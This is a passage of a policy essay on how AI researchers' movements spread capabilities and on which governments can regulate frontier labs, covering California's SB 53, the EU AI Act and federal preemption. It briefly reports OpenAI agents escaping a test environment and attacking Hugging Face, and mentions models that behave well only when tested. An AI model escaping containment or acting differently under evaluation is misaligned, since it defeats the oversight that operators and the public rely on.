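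The assumption of independence is less realistic because colleagues often leave together. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to found a start-up. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one major departure can set off others.

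Suppose the 20 people form four teams of five, and each team has a 10% chance of leaving together and otherwise stays. Each person is as likely to leave as before, but the chance that anyone leaves falls from 88% to about 34%. When a team does leave, however, the rival gets five people who already know how to work together. That could matter a great deal if no single person knows the whole method. If a rival needed any three of the 20, and they moved independently, its chance of getting them within a year would be only about 32%.

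### DeepSeek and other ways to catch up

A laboratory can also learn from its rivals without hiring anyone. Until a few years ago, it could read about most important methods in public papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Some companies release a model's weights, the numbers that result from training, so that anyone can run and modify the model. A laboratory can also train its own model on the outputs of a rival's, which is called distillation. Or it can discover a rival's method independently, which is easier once the rival has shown that the line of research works.

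DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company far from the Bay Area catching up quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. OpenAI said that more of this training gave better results, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper explaining the method.

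Researchers moving from American laboratories probably contributed little to DeepSeek's R1 model. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek more plausibly developed its methods independently, since it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 seven months before OpenAI previewed o1.

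Distillation may have contributed too. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, though it acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Those answers could have improved DeepSeek's model, but they would not have included o1's hidden reasoning.

The real gap was longer than four months, because OpenAI had been working on o1 for some time before showing it to the public. DeepSeek also had other AI developers nearby, since Alibaba and several others are based in Hangzhou. The case shows that a laboratory some 10,000 kilometres from San Francisco can catch up within months, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have done so faster in Palo Alto.

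### Closing the written channels

Laboratories can control what they publish more easily than where their employees go. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan reports that Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have made the company less attractive to people who wanted to do open research. If they are right, the rules slowed the spread of Google's knowledge through publication but also gave the people who had that knowledge a reason to leave.

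University researchers' moves into industry have a similar effect on publication. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, describes a shift from open knowledge towards patents as young AI researchers join large companies. As laboratories publish less, rivals have to get more of their knowledge from people rather than papers. Studies of earlier years, when more of the important methods were public, may therefore understate how much job changes matter now.

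### Less time for caution, but shared safety methods

A laboratory with a long lead can spend extra months testing a model without falling behind. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for making very advanced AI safe, but a lead of one to two months would leave none. By the same reasoning, when capabilities spread faster among American laboratories, rivals catch up sooner with any laboratory that waits. This matters only if the leading laboratory would use its extra time for caution, and it might instead build the next model to get further ahead.

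Methods for making AI safer spread in the same ways. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a technique for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, which used the technique to train its models. The technique also made language models much more useful as products, so slowing its spread would have delayed progress in both safety and capabilities.

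Laboratories have less commercial reason to hide methods that only improve safety, and a rival can adopt a published method without hiring anyone. Restrictions on job changes might therefore slow the spread of capabilities more than the spread of safety methods. But some safety knowledge is tacit too, such as how to recognise that a model is behaving well only because it is being tested. A six-month noncompete would delay a researcher who could teach this skill to a less careful laboratory by as much as it would delay one who knew how to train a more powerful model.

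## Which governments gain power over frontier AI from where researchers work

A government that hosts a laboratory's researchers has some powers that other governments lack, but fewer than the clustering of researchers suggests. Several of the laws that now cover frontier laboratories apply because the laboratories sell to customers in the jurisdiction, wherever their researchers work.

### Four ways to reach a laboratory

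A basis of jurisdiction is the fact that lets a government apply its law to a company. Four matter most for frontier AI.

A government's strongest source of power over a company is having the company's seat in its territory. In the United States, a state's courts can hear almost any claim against a company headquartered or incorporated there, even if the events happened elsewhere. Headquarters are usually near the researchers, but Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 and then opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California, two years later.

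Of a government's powers over frontier AI, its power over employees depends most directly on where researchers work. Researchers are generally covered by the employment law of the place where they work, which is why a noncompete can bind a researcher in London but not one in San Francisco. The host government can also tax researchers' pay, call them as witnesses without another government's help, and send inspectors into their offices.

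Sales give power to any government with a large market, even if no researchers live there. Data centres give power to whoever controls the land, permits and electricity. Laboratories often train models far from their staff. OpenAI uses a large site in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses Amazon's computers in Indiana. So only the first two bases of power clearly depend on where researchers are, and the first depends on it only loosely.

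### California, from veto to shutdown orders

California has the best claim to power from hosting AI researchers, and for a while it used that power sparingly. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would curtail innovation, as CalMatters reported.

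Newsom's veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Two years later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) used the same count to support stricter rules, so the concentration of companies was evidently compatible with either policy.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called the state "the epicenter of global AI innovation" and said this gave it a unique opportunity to support the technology while addressing its risks. Newsom then signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials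 summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the logic as a way to produce evidence for later rules. The companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose what they did, and lets the state check.

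Neither threshold in SB 53 refers to location, so a developer with no office in California can meet both, though the state would find it harder to enforce the law against such a developer. The whistleblower protection depends more on where people work, because it is employment law, and it is unlikely to protect a Google DeepMind researcher in London. It bars developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which probably leaves out most of the people who train models.

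California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got his power over OpenAI from long-established charity law. OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, it needed Bonta not to object. Delaware's attorney general had similar power because OpenAI is incorporated there. In October 2025, Bonta accepted a plan that left the charity in control and gave its safety committee authority to halt releases. OpenAI also committed to staying in California. Charity law doesn't give the state similar power over Google or Anthropic, which were never charities.

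In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom's order of 18 September gave state agencies two months to advise on placing independent auditors inside laboratories, verifying companies' safety reports, widening the definition of a reportable incident and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. The kill switch idea came from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

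Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, supported much of this. In a letter of 15 October, Anthropic proposed that evaluators report serious risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to stop a model's release, its internal use or further work on it. Anthropic also wanted companies to pay auditors through a state-run fund, and warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort. In its reply five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders to block models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*.

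The experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, went further than either company. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

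These are still proposals. Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on them, and Newsom has promised another order so agencies can prepare before the bills pass, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put shutdown authority into law.

Meanwhile Bonta has used general law, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack for alleged unfair business practices and public nuisance. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, while publicly disclosing 27 incidents. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that rate even 10,000 violations would cost each defendant only $25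 million, so the penalties matter less than the court orders he wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### Rules that work from a distance

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank. No leading laboratory is headquartered in either state. New York's RAISE Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, a condition any widely sold model will meet. Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired both states' frameworks, although New York's legislature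 passed its first version before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought New York's law close to California's.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

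The fines show how little hosting matters to this kind of power. For a laboratory with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximums would be roughly:

| Law | What brings a developer under it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Computing power used in training; revenue for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
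| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | $1.5 billion |

Controlling market access gives a government only limited power, however. A company can withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A rule that applies when a model goes on sale may also come too late to prevent harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running experimental models in OpenAI's own tests. Californian officials are better placed to find out about such tests, since the engineers who run them and the managers who can stop them are mostly in the state.

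The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read that clause as also limiting state laws that affect business in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. Almost all pork sold in California comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and let the ban stand.

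States may not discriminate against out-of-state companies, and a majority of Supreme Court justices would let courts strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. New York can probably still require a safety framework for models sold to New Yorkers, even if a company has to change how it works in San Francisco. A New York rule on training a model that nobody in New York uses would be much easier to challenge in court. California could defend the same rule as a regulation of work done within its borders. Hosting researchers therefore gives a state a legal advantage, but only in regulating work done in that state.

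### What Congress could take away

Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, but the president cannot do so alone. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 instead directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal preemption move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The group is plainly right about the president, but an agency can sometimes preempt state law, though only within powers Congress has given it.

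In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill. It would suspend state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Development is what a state where AI developers are based is best placed to regulate, so California would lose more power from such a bill than a state that only regulates how people use AI. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

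That same week a frontier developer offered a softer version, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states, so they could not tighten the rules after the next incident.

According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November, would set a federal floor. A floor normally leaves states free to add stricter rules. Hashim thinks the states offer the best chance of fast, decisive action because federal legislation within a few months is unlikely.

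As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced California's SB 53. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue, although a federal standard has become more likely. California therefore keeps its extra power only as long as Congress does not override it, whereas no comparable authority can overrule the EU.

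### Influence without a statute in London

Britain hosts the second-largest group of researchers, yet Parliament appears to have passed no law specific to frontier AI. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The government instead has the AI Security Institute, a body founded in 2023 that tests models for dangerous abilities.

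The UK's AI Security Institute depends on London's pool of specialists. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and few governments could recruit such people without asking them to move. The institute's expertise gives companies a reason to cooperate, since it can find weaknesses they missed. In 2024, it tested versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before their release.

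But the testing depends on voluntary agreements, and being nearby does not guarantee access. Google DeepMind, which is also based in London, confirmed to Time magazine in 2025 that it had not given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. The institute also announced a San Francisco office in 2024, which suggests that London was too far from people it needed to talk to.

Britain has some unused power over the AI companies it hosts. Since 2022 the government has been able to block takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before the government had this power, and DeepMind's parent company in California now has the final say over its models.

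### What researchers tell governments

Researchers often know about a danger before any regulator does. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People can sign a letter from anywhere, but a government can more easily get testimony from researchers, talk to them privately and recruit them if they live nearby.

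Researchers are also voters and donors. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees' political donations in 2026 aligned with Anthropic's politics rather than those of their own leadership. A local politician therefore cannot assume that a laboratory's staff want what its lobbyists ask for.

Regulators and AI companies hire from the same small pool of people. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 California report and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Hiring from this pool brings expertise into government, but officials who may later want a job at a laboratory have a reason not to antagonise the laboratories. Auditors face a similar problem.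 An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, told a California Senate hearing about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, Lost Coast Outpost reported.

Contracts can cut off this source of information. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists exposed it. In November 2026 a dispute arose over Google DeepMind contracts that restrict criticism.

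British law voids a contract term if it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning about a danger to health or safety. California law protects employees who report lawbreaking, and SB 53 adds some protection for reports of catastrophic danger. A researcher who only thinks a laboratory is moving too fast would have trouble relying on any of these rules. A government could change that through employment law for researchers who work in its territory. This is one of the few powers it would lack if the laboratory had only customers there.

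### Would the companies leave?

Companies often respond to proposed regulation by threatening to leave. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing in part that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that companies could not avoid it by moving because it also applied to companies based elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed relocating if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

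The evidence since then is mostly against an exodus. The laboratories stayed after SB 53 took effect. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026), California was seeing record investment in August 2026, led by those two companies. Investment during a boom is weak evidence about the effect of regulation, though, because companies might have invested even more under lighter rules. It is also a poor guide to how they would respond to the much stricter proposals of November.

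A laboratory that leaves a cluster on its own gives up the shared pool of recruits, and it gains little if the rules depend on where it sells its products. The more realistic danger for California is that companies keep their headquarters in San Francisco but gradually place more of their new research jobs in London, New York or Zurich.

The host also has its own reasons to go easy. California's budget relies on proceeds from AI stocks, as Walters (2026) argues in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*. The state taxes gains on shares as ordinary income, at a top rate of 13.3%. Suppose a laboratory's Californian employees made $20 billion in taxable gains in one year. At the top rate, the state would collect

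$$\$20 \text{ billion} \times 13.3\% \approx \$2.7 \text{ billion}.$$

This money depends mainly on where the employees live, so California could lose some of it if they moved away, even if the company kept its headquarters there. A government without laboratories has no such revenue to lose, so the EU can regulate at less cost to itself, although it also wants to attract AI companies.

The veto of SB 1047 fits this account, but the events of 2026 show that other pressures can outweigh the incentive. Public alarm after the Hugging Face attack made stricter rules more popular, and the laboratories themselves asked for them.

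### When AI does the research

All these advantages depend on people doing the research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans still supervised the work. If the share keeps rising, laboratories will need fewer researchers and more computers to make the same progress, which could shift power towards the governments of places that host data centres, such as Texas and Indiana.

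Governments that host data centres already have strong control, since they can refuse permits or limit electricity. Walters notes that voters imposed dozens of local bans or moratoriums on data centres in 2026. Most of these apply to new buildings, and officials who approve power lines rarely know what the computers inside are doing. A laboratory can also send some work to another site over a network faster than a researcher can move house, but only if it has spare capacity elsewhere. A state that hosts a very large training site may therefore have considerable leverage until the company builds or rents a replacement.

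California would keep its power over the companies as long as their managers stayed in the state. A San Francisco court can order OpenAI to stop a training run in Texas because the order binds the company. It is less certain that California could regulate the run directly, since *Ross* concerned goods sold in the state. The November recommendations may test whether it can. They would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would let the state limit that automation.
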